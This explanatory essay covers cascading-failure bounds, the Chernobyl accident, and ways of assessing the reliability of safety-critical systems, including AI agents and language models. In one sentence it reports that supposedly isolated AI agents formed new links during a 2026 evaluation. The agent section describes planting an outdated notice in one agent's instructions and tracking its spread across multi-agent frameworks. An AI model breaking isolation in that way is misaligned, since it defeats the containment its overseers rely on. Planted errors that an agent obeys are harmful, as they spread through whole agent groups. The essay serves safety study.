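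If they halve the effect of lines on computers and of computers on lines, the eigenvalue drops to 0.8. The expected totals are then the entries of

I + M + M² + … = (I − M)^(−1),

and one failed line leads on average to 3.1 failed lines, itself included, and 2.8 failed computers.

### Networks and isolation cells

Often a part can affect only the few others it is linked to. Suppose every part has four links and a failure crosses each link with probability p. A part that failed because of one neighbour can pass the failure along its three other links, so k = 3p. Cascades stay small if p is below one third, the percolation threshold. Above it, a single failure may reach a sizeable share of the network, however large it is.

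The average number of links is a poor guide to the threshold. If d is the number of links a part has and the links are otherwise random, then

k = p × (average of d² − average of d) / (average of d).

The squares appear because a failure spreading along links is more likely to reach a part with many links. In a network where 99% of the parts have two links and 1% are hubs with 202, parts still average four links, but k is now 102p, and the threshold falls from 33% to about 1%.

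An engineer can avoid estimating p by dividing the system into cells with no links between them. If 1,000 parts sit in cells of 20, one failure can destroy at most 20 parts, even if k is 5 inside the cell. The ten-litre tank gave a bound of the same kind.

Failures can spread between real cells because parts in different cells usually have to work together. Suppose that each failed part causes a failure in another cell with probability 0.01. A cell that fails completely then causes failures in at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 other cells on average. If we treat each cell as a single part, the average total is at most 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 failed cells, or 25 failed parts. The hard limit of 20 failed parts is therefore replaced by an average of at most 25, with a small chance of a larger failure. If the probability rises to 0.05, each failed cell can cause failures in one other cell on average and the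 bound no longer holds, though smaller cells would tolerate a higher probability.

### A reactor that runs at k = 1

The nuclear chain reaction is a well-known cascade that people control. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. Some escape, and other materials absorb some before they can split another nucleus. Here k is the average number of further splittings that one splitting causes. Nobody can forecast the path of a single neutron, but operators can adjust k by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core.

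The formula 1/(1 − k) is useful while a reactor is shut down. A small neutron source in the core keeps starting chains, and the detectors count more neutrons as the chains get longer. Each time the distance between k and 1 halves, the count roughly doubles, so operators can see k approaching 1.

To produce steady power, though, the reactor has to run at exactly k = 1, where the table above gives no comfort. Two pieces of physics make this manageable. About 0.65% of the neutrons appear late, mostly seconds after the splitting, when its fragments decay. If k rises to 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone would give only 1.001 × 0.9935 = 0.9945, so their chains die out and the reaction has to wait for the late ones. Power then grows by one or two per cent a second. If every neutron were prompt and a generation lasted a ten-thousandth of a second, power would grow by a factor of

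1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

in the first second. This is roughly what operators face once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share of 0.65%.

The other safeguard is feedback that, in many designs, weakens the chain reaction as the core heats up, for instance because hot water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium easily. Suppose an operator pulls out a rod and raises k to 1.001, and each 1% increase in power lowers k by 0.0001. Power rises by 10% and then stops rising, because k is back at 1. To rely on this, the designer has to know how much k can rise and that heating always lowers it. If each 1% increase in power raised k by 0.0001 instead, power would keep growing until something else stopped it.

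### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs neutrons. When some of it boils, the chain reaction can strengthen because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity (roughly the amount by which k exceeds 1) for each added percentage point of steam.

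*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, shows how much this coefficient depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel it was −0.00013, and losing all the coolant would have lowered reactivity by twice the delayed share of neutrons. Once the reactor had settled into regular refuelling, it was between +0.0002 and +0.00025, and losing all the coolant would have raised reactivity by four to five times that share. The design documents gave the coefficient as negative for both states.

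In normal operation, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a rapid rise in power still reduced reactivity. Anyone who tested the reactor under those conditions would have correctly concluded that it corrected itself. On the night of the accident, a rise in power increased reactivity instead. The operators were running the reactor at low power for a test, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To keep the reaction going, they withdrew most of the control rods, which made the void coefficient more positive.

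The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* records that calculations after the accident put the figure just before the test at eight. The operators probably did not know this. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operators also thought the limit was there to help them spread the power evenly, and did not know that it affected the feedback.

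When the test began, some of the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam, and reactivity rose. The emergency shutdown then probably made things worse. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and each had a graphite section below the absorbing part. As a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and strengthened the reaction there. Engineers had discovered this effect at another RBMK plant, in Lithuania, in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

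The core was also so large, seven metres high and nearly twelve across, that distant regions hardly affected one another. Just before the accident, the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves were running almost independently. A single value of k for the whole core could therefore be close to 1 while the lower half was well above it. For a safety case, an engineer must establish the sign of the feedback in every state the plant can enter, and for each region that can run away by itself. If she can't, she has to make the doubtful states physically unreachable.

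### What breaks the bound

An engineer who relies on k being below 1 has to estimate it, and when k is near 1, a small error greatly changes the expected total. Suppose she studies recordings of falls on similar stairs and reports k = 0.9 ± 0.15. The expected total is 4 at the bottom of that range, 0.75, and 10 at 0.9. At the top, 1.05, the formula gives no finite answer, and a single fall has about a 9% chance of spreading until it runs out of people. Her estimate is therefore compatible with both a harmless staircase and a deadly one. If 0.15 is the standard error and the errors are normally distributed, the probability that k exceeds 1 is about one in four.

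If the counts are Poisson, the standard error after tracing n falls is √(k/n), so 40 falls would give her ±0.15. She would need about 360 to reduce the error to 0.05, and even then the top of the two-standard-error range would just reach 1. Changing the stairs would be better. If extra handrails brought k down to 0.5, the same 40 falls would give an upper figure of about 0.72 and an expected total of no more than 3.6 falls. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* notes an advantage of the model, which is that its parameters can be estimated from much less data than a direct count of large cascades would need. That helps only if large cascades spread in the same way as the small ones she traced.

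A common cause can start many failures at once. If a burst pipe makes 30 people slip together, the expected total at k = 0.5 is 30 × 2 = 60 falls. The bound for each initial fall still holds, but it doesn't limit how many people slip initially. At Chernobyl, the enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two channels rupturing together, which would have seemed more than adequate to an analyst who assumed that channels fail one at a time. According to the IAEA, the pressure from more than two simultaneous ruptures would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which would sever all the remaining channels.

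Load can change k abruptly. Suppose ten power lines share a city's supply equally and each carries 80% of what it can bear. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89% each, and none of them fails. If they start at 92%, losing one pushes the rest to 102%, and all nine fail. A 15% rise in demand has increased the number of further failures from zero to nine. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) finds a similar divide in a model where failed parts pass on random shares of their load. Depending on the loads, a large system is either immune to a general breakdown or has a definite chance of one after a single failure. A value of k measured under light load is therefore a poor guide to its value under heavy load.

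Some researchers suspect that power grids drift towards k = 1 by themselves, which would explain why large blackouts are as common as they are. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* says it is unclear how this would work. Whether or not they are right, an engineer should keep measuring k as the load grows.

Links that nobody modelled raise k, but the calculation leaves them out. If a failure causes 0.9 others through the known links and 0.15 through a forgotten one, the true k is 1.05. Unmodelled links can do more damage to isolation cells, because their guarantee depends on having no links at all. If fifty cells read from one database, an error in the database can affect all fifty. The parts may also form new links while the system is running, as supposedly isolated AI agents did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

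### Keeping k below 1 among software agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron propose this kind of bound for companies that run many AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), published in August, they define k as the average number of secondary failures per failure and set the target

k < 1 under worst-case load.

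To meet this requirement, a company would record which agents share data or tools, and divide the agents into isolation cells with circuit breakers between them. It would use different underlying models for critical tasks, so that one flaw does not affect every agent at once. It would estimate k by replaying real traffic through a simulated copy of the whole agent population, and monitor whether very large error cascades are becoming more common.

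These measures match the weaknesses of the bound quite well. Cells impose a hard limit on the size of a cascade only if they are completely isolated. Telukunta and colleagues write that cells limit the worst cascade to the size of a cell by keeping the network below the percolation threshold, but being below the threshold only makes large cascades rare. Watching the tail gives warning slowly. At k = 0.9, fewer than one cascade in 50 involves more than 100 failures, so a company would need hundreds of cascades to see the tail clearly.

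Nobody has yet shown that the proposal keeps k below 1. The paper's three studies all use public documents, and none measures k. One classified 62 incidents and found that interactions between agents played a part in 27% of them. Another examined 22 software tools, none of which fully covered this kind of risk. The third found no public evidence of the proposed measures against it in any of 35 company deployments. That may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, since the study counted missing evidence as a missing capability. The paper also draws on its authors' experience of running such systems, but leaves controlled simulation for later work.

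In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how errors spread. They added an outdated notice to one agent's instructions, saying that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, the error eventually spread to every agent, including in some groups with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in the central agent spread to every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker agent spread to about 10% of the agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

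They also fitted a model in which each agent that believes the error passes it to each reader with some probability per round, and drops it with another. The error grows at first if

(chance of passing it on) × (largest eigenvalue of the network) > (chance of dropping it).

Dividing the left side by the right gives a rough equivalent of k. For groups in which every agent reads every other, the fitted chances were 0.37 and 0.025. Even two such agents, whose network has an eigenvalue of 1, would have a ratio of about 15. That ratio is for one plausible error that the researchers chose. A company would need to know the average over the mistakes agents make by themselves, and agents may reject most of those.

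The condition can also mislead in the other direction. In a strict one-way chain, no agent can influence an earlier one, so the largest eigenvalue is 0 and an error never grows in the model's sense, but it may still pass through every agent. For a short chain, the number of agents is a better limit on how far the error spreads than anything based on k.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much each agent's output changes when its input contains an error. They combined these measurements, using the same kind of matrix sum as for the lines and computers, to predict how strongly whole groups of agents would react to errors. Across three language models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a statistical method that ignored the individual agents. An explanation built from the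 parts therefore helped to distinguish fragile groups from sturdier ones. But a ranking doesn't set an upper limit on the damage, and Yu and colleagues state that their scores are not probabilities of failure. To claim that k is below 1 for a particular group of agents, a company would still have to trace several hundred of the group's errors under heavy load and count what each one caused.

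## What a record of safe operation can show, and what an explanation adds

An engineer's proof about a crowd or a reactor depends on her account of how the system works, and that account may be wrong. A sceptical assessor could avoid relying on a bad theory by looking only at how the system has behaved, but he would then have no practical way to check the strictest safety requirements.

### Counting failure-free hours

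Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, the assessor needs a run so long that a system at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time. With λ set to the limit,

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ.

For the civil aircraft target of one catastrophic event per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

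Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long to show that it is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take about 114 years, and few test budgets allow more than ten copies.

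Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examine two shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from debugging. In an experiment they cite, programmers corrected a program each time it failed. Between the first correction and the sixth, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight after 23 corrections. But by then the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take another 340,000 years.

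The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably contain no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would then underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently.

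Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued more broadly against such requirements in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that testing, debugging trends, redundancy and good engineering practice each run into limits as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but often still falls short by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they thought the message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment would detect a failure.

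They denied setting any general limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, because that depends on the system and the evidence available. Some readers had taken them to mean that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Systems can often be shown to meet modest requirements. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

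Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s, uses software to shut down its reactor. The software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the station also had a simpler shutdown system without software, for which engineers could claim greater reliability. Later tests, designed to represent real operation, supported the one-in-1,000 figure.

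### An explanation as a starting probability

Suppose now that the engineer has an explanation of why a certain failure cannot happen, and that the assessor gives it a probability θ of being right. If it is wrong, the system fails on each trial with some probability p, about which he claims to know nothing. The system then completes n independent trials without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it fails on the next trial is

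(1 − θ)p(1 − p)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways to get a clean record: either the mechanism rules out the failure, or the failure was possible but didn't happen. The numerator is the probability that the failure was possible, didn't happen the first n times, and then happens the next time.

The assessor doesn't know p, so he uses the value that gives the highest chance of failure on the next trial. A high p would have made the clean record very unlikely, and a tiny p makes failure on the next trial very unlikely, so the worst value lies in between, near 1/n. For θ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the worst value is about 1 in 780, and the chance of failure on the next trial is at most 2.8 in 10,000. For θ = 0.9 and the same n, the maximum chance is 3.9 in 100,000. If he spreads his doubt over several values of p, the chance is never higher than for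 the worst single value.

| θ | Before any trial | After 1,000 clean trials | After a million clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bound | No bound | No bound |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 270 million |

With θ = 0 the formula reduces to p, which could be anything up to 1. Even a million clean trials then count for nothing, because an assessor who starts with no beliefs can always suppose that the system was lucky. Statisticians often avoid this by assuming that every value of p was equally likely at the start, which gives an estimate of about one in 1,000 after 1,000 clean trials. That estimate is reasonable, but it comes partly from the assumption.

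The maximum is always less than (1 − θ)/(eθn), so the bound tightens both as the record grows and as doubt about the explanation shrinks. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the maximum as much as making the record seven times longer. A thousand clean trials are good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, so the record protects us if the explanation is badly wrong. But those trials are useless for telling a rate of one in a million from zero, and for rates that low we have to rely on the explanation.

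The strictest targets remain hard to reach. If each hour of flight is a trial and θ is 0.9, it takes 39 million hours without failure to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. This target is weaker than 95% confidence in the rate, but one aircraft would still need about 4,500 years of continuous flight to meet it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could meet it in 13 years, but would have to carry passengers before the evidence was complete.

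These figures cover only the next trial. If θ = 0.9 and the system has completed 1,000 trials without failure, its chance of failing is at most 2.6% in the next 1,000 trials, 7.3% in the next 10,000, and 10% over an unlimited future. The last figure is 1 − θ, so the record does nothing to lower it. Assurance for a period much longer than the record therefore has to come from the explanation.

### What could justify θ

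θ is the probability that the failure cannot happen, so the engineer's assumptions have to be right as well as her reasoning. Someone might wedge a door open at the stadium, so an honest θ for the claim that the concourse never holds more than 900 people is close to zero. She would do better to claim that this happens on fewer than, say, one evening in 10,000, and give a probability for that. For the claim that a ten-litre tank never spills more than ten litres, θ can be very close to 1.

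Bishop and colleagues think experts are more comfortable judging whether a simple, carefully verified system might be completely correct than assigning a tiny failure probability to a complicated one they know contains faults. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because good engineering practice aims to avoid and remove all faults, following it is evidence that the system may be perfect rather than evidence of a particular failure rate.

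Experience with earlier explanations could provide a number for confidence in a new one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest asking what fraction of similar systems with a similar proof turned out to be free of safety faults. If the proof later failed for two of 20 systems, 0.9 would be a reasonable starting estimate, to be lowered for differences between those systems and this one. The data are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

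The engineer must not count the same evidence twice. If she adjusted her explanation to fit the first 1,000 trials, she can't use those trials both to raise θ and as part of n. A better source of support for a higher θ is a test of the mechanism, such as a drill in which she blocks the stairs and checks that the turnstiles slow down. The stairs don't block on most ordinary evenings, so a long run of such evenings may provide very little evidence about whether the turnstiles would work when needed.

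### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation with θ is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, which updates on evidence using the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs one can defend. A prior assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, which hardly any expert can honestly supply.

Bishop and colleagues start from a single belief, such as an expert being 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the expert can only justify putting the chance of failure on a demand at about 1.05%, nearly all of which comes from the 1% of doubt. After just 50 demands without failure, the figure drops to one in 1,750. It never falls below one in 2,000, however long the system runs without failure, because the worst prior consistent with the belief puts the other 99%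 of the probability exactly at that limit. To justify a lower figure, the expert has to defend a second belief. This could be some confidence in a stricter limit, which then becomes the new floor, or some probability that the system has no faults at all, in which case the figure keeps falling as the failure-free record grows.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of such beliefs, and for records that include failures. They show how much a conclusion can depend on the shape of the prior. An assessor who thinks all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 clean demands to be about 99% sure that the next 46 will go well. He needs 46,861 if he defends only two of the beliefs this prior implies: a one in a million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million, and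 a one in 10,000 chance that it is below one in 10,000.

In the calculation with θ, a single failure removes the bound, because it refutes the claim that failure is impossible and the remaining doubt is compatible with any failure rate. Salako and Muhammad argue that this isn't excessive caution, because the assessor said nothing about what he would believe if the system was imperfect. If he had also defended a belief that an imperfect system would still be very reliable, he could regain some confidence through further trials.

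Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suppose instead that the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human, perhaps because it has a simple backup system, which engineers can verify, that stops the car when the main software fails. The assessor then needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach the same conclusion.

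We can check this with odds. He starts at 9 to 1 and has to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. The least favourable alternative is a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because it is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Each mile without a fatality slightly raises the odds that the car is safe, and 69 million of them are enough to multiply those odds by 19/9. If he starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than in the RAND study. A good explanation therefore greatly reduces the driving needed, but a weak one doesn't help. Waymo, then among the leading companies, had driven a little over 20 million miles when they wrote.

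A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. Take θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean trials again. The worst p for the next trial is about one in 960. If an assessor keeps that value when he asks about the next 10,000 trials, he gets a 3.8% chance of failure. The true maximum is 7.3%, which comes from a lower p that makes the clean record more likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake is always optimistic, so the assessor has to find the worst prior separately for each question.

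### Releasing a system in stages

If a record of safe operation supports claims about a future of roughly its own length, a company can extend its use of a system in stages. Early stages expose few people to risk, and each safe stage strengthens the case for a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out such a policy for self-driving cars in 2022, called "confidence bootstrapping", according to Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

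Suppose that θ is 0.9 and that the company begins with 1,000 clean trials, then doubles its record with each stage. The chance of failure in any one stage, if the earlier ones had no failures, is at most 2.6%. Ten stages take the record past a million trials. The chance that the system fails at some point can still be as high as 10%, but working in stages limits the number of failures. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a company that ran a million trials before looking at the results would have about 500 failures, while a company that stops at the first would have only one, provided that it notices the failure and can stop in time.

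*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends a similar approach. Safety engineers have traditionally assumed that the first unit they release is already safe enough and will need no further changes. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can show this before release for cars that rely on machine learning. They would allow release if the expected level of safety is acceptable, even with a real chance that the risk is higher than desired, as long as the company can rely on feedback to reduce the uncertainty quickly. The approach is weakest in the first stage, because other people on the road bear the risk when the operating record is shortest. At that stage, the safety case has to rely mostly on the explanation.

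The decision to move to the next stage should depend on more than the success rate so far. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares two ways of approving software that lands a vehicle, and finds that relying on the observed success rate leads to overconfidence near the required level. Suppose a controller must land safely 95% of the time and does so in 97 of 100 attempts. If we assume at the start that all success rates are equally likely, the probability that it meets the requirement is only about 75%.

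Results from each stage can also feed back into the safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats each safeguard's failure probability as a prior, to be updated by counting how often the safeguard fails once the system is in use. The updated probability is then used to recalculate the risk of the whole system.

### Records that leave out details

Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what happens when a record shows that failures occurred but not what kind they were. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which has to intervene when a manoeuvre is unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If neither has happened, it makes no difference that the record leaves out the type of failure.

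After one failure, knowing what kind of failure it was can greatly change the conclusion. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. But suppose he knows that it missed a danger, and all his confidence was in monitors that fail only by intervening needlessly. The failure rules these out, and no number of later successes will restore his confidence. The less detailed record therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though he used the most cautious method in both cases.

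If he can defend a minimum rate for each kind of failure, based on how well the best comparable monitors perform, a finite number of successes is enough again. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, he still needs about 1,000 times as many successes as he would calculate from the vaguer record. When the details are lost, they recommend calculating his confidence for every combination of failures that fits the record and using the lowest.

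They also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, his confidence rises at first as clean trials accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may just mean that conditions stayed easy. The stadium's engineer learns little about wet stairs from fifty quiet matches in one dry summer, and would learn hardly any more from another fifty that summer. She can use her explanation to identify which conditions matter and make sure her record includes them.

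### Extrapolating to rare events

An engineer learns more from an evening without a crush if she records the largest number of people on the concourse, rather than only whether a crush occurred, because she can then see how close the evening came to one. Extreme-value theory was developed for data like these. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, so she can fit a curve to the largest values seen so far and extend it to larger crowds.

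Suppose the largest number of people exceeds 600 at one match in ten, 650 at one in 100 and 700 at one in 1,000. If each further 50 people continues to make the event ten times rarer, the number will exceed 850 at one match in a million. But perhaps people start to block the head of the stairs once there are 750, which would make numbers above 850 much more common. Or perhaps the turnstiles slow down as the concourse fills, which would make such numbers rarer or impossible. All three possibilities fit the same data below 700. She needs to understand how the concourse fills to know whether she can extend the curve.

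*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the theory to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. A model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so a query that it refuses almost every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, estimate the probability q that each test query gets a harmful answer, which is far more informative than checking whether a single answer is harmful.

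They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast of the worst query among that many.

In an invented example, the worst 1% of queries get a harmful answer at least once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 10^4. A straight line in ψ means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, so the next two exponents are 2.67 and 1.78. Among 100,000 queries, we should therefore expect one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no query in a test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

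To test the method, they had one model write queries asking for instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries in each set. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries for groups of 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

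These forecasts could help a developer find and fix weaknesses before release, but they don't provide a bound, since a third of them were too low. Jones and colleagues note that relying on only ten scores makes the results sensitive to which queries were in the test. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, because sampling full answers many times takes a lot of compute. This measure may miss other ways the model could help someone do harm.

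### When the system or its surroundings change

All these methods assume that future trials resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, and the attackers in their study don't adapt. Real attackers can see which queries fail and try something different. The 1/n in a forecast then no longer applies to the queries people send.

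Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a car's record still counts when it moves to another city or gets a new version of its software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all those miles count and it needs no more. If he is 99% sure, it has to drive another 19 million miles in the second city. If he is 80% sure, it needs 170 million there, more than the first city required, because his strong belief in the design applied only to the car in the first city.

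Driving more in the first city eventually makes things worse. A long clean record there suggests that the car is exceptionally safe in that city, but it can't reduce the doubt that the second city is different. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives one example in which, with 200 clean trials in the new setting, 1,000 trials in the old one raise confidence that the car meets its requirement from 84% to 90%, and by then the figure has almost stopped rising.

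Repairing a fault also changes the system, so an engineer who fixes the cause of a failure may want to restart the count and ignore the earlier trials. As Salako and Muhammad explain in their 2025 paper, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference. If all failure rates are considered equally likely at the start, the number of demands needed then rises from 4,602 with no failures to 9,229 if one fails.

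The engineer's explanation can help her decide which changes matter. If the limit on the concourse comes from the turnstiles, a new away team shouldn't affect it, and she can keep using her record of how well the turnstiles hold the limit. An update to their software could affect it even if everything looks the same to the spectators, so she needs to examine the new program and repeat the drill. With a system that learns while it runs, she may not know when such a change has happened. Salako and Muhammad say that their 2026 results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment, and a system that never stops learning may not stay the same long enough for her to build a useful record.

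## Hazards the explanation leaves out

An engineer's proof that a system is safe covers only the causes of harm in her model, and a record without failures covers only conditions like those in which she collected it. Nobody can list everything else that might go wrong in a complex system. Some safety researchers conclude that explanations of such systems deserve little confidence. Others think engineers can protect people even from unforeseen causes of harm by limiting how the system behaves.

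### Three gaps in what an engineer knows

The stadium's engineer may know that something can happen without knowing when. For example, the stairs get blocked at about one match in ten, but she can't predict which. Her proof about the turnstiles holds whether or not the stairs are blocked, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it.

She may also understand a mechanism but not have seen it under some conditions. Suppose she has watched the concourse with up to 600 people on it. She can feed the turnstiles a false count of 850 to check that they slow down. But people who walk patiently at 600 may start pushing at 850, which is harder to test. A bound covers an untested regime only if all its assumptions still hold there. Chernobyl's designers made assumptions about the effect of steam that did not hold in an untested regime.

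The most dangerous gap is a mechanism missing from the model. Suppose the turnstile computer works out how many people are on the concourse by adding those who enter and subtracting those who pass a sensor on the stairs. One evening it starts to hail, and 200 people who have reached the street run back up for shelter. The sensor records each of them as leaving. If there were 300 people on the concourse, there are now 500, but the computer's figure is 100. It therefore admits 267 people a minute instead of 133, and the true limit on the concourse is

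900 + 2 × 200 = 1,300.

No proof about the turnstiles covers this, because the engineer treated the stairs as an exit. A record of safe operation does better in one respect, since it counts accidents from every cause, known or unknown. But a mechanism that has never operated has left nothing to count. If ε is the probability of harm that her model allows, and q is the chance that something outside the model intervenes, then

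P(harm) ≤ ε + q.

If ε is the earlier bound of one in 28,000 for a dangerous queue and q is one in 100, the total is about 1.004%. Halving ε reduces it only to 1.002%, so she should stop refining the proof and work on q, or on limiting the harm when something unexpected happens.

### Accidents without a broken part

*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) argues that accidents in complex systems emerge from ordinary interactions, so investigators who search for a broken part often miss what happened. It cites an analysis of American aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96% of these accidents largely to the flight crew, and 81% to people alone.

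One of Dekker and colleagues' counterexamples is an incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Scott Snook, a researcher who studied the incident, expected to find careless pilots and inattentive controllers. Each time he looked closely he came away sympathetic, and he found nobody whose behaviour was abnormal. Another counterexample is a crew at Taipei who took off from a closed runway after a taxiway light had burnt out. An investigator could stop at the light, but Dekker and colleagues also ask why international lighting rules did not bind the airport, and trace the answer to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations.

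Dekker and colleagues conclude that an investigation can never uncover one true story. Investigators choose which events to include, and the system has already changed by the time they arrive. Dekker and colleagues would rather collect several accounts that partly contradict one another. They deny that every account is as good as any other, but say that no procedure can decide which is correct, so it is hard to know what to repair. They do accept that people in complex systems can assess the probabilities of outcomes, though not certainties, and a safety claim often needs only a probability.

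The sociologist Charles Perrow had gone further in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system if its parts interact in ways nobody planned and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. He called such accidents normal because the structure of the system produces them, even if they are rare. But we can't infer how often an accident will happen from the fact that it is inevitable, and it may still be rare enough to accept.

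Perrow's warning about safeguards is useful to engineers. Dekker and colleagues explain that people who blame accidents on faulty parts tend to add backups and barriers, and that each addition creates new relationships between parts. A system of 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact, and adding five safeguards raises that to 300.

### Constraints instead of a list of causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects the idea that safety engineering depends on perfect foresight. She writes in *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything can be foreseen and prevented. She is answering the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, but her reply also applies to some of what Dekker and colleagues say about conventional safety work.

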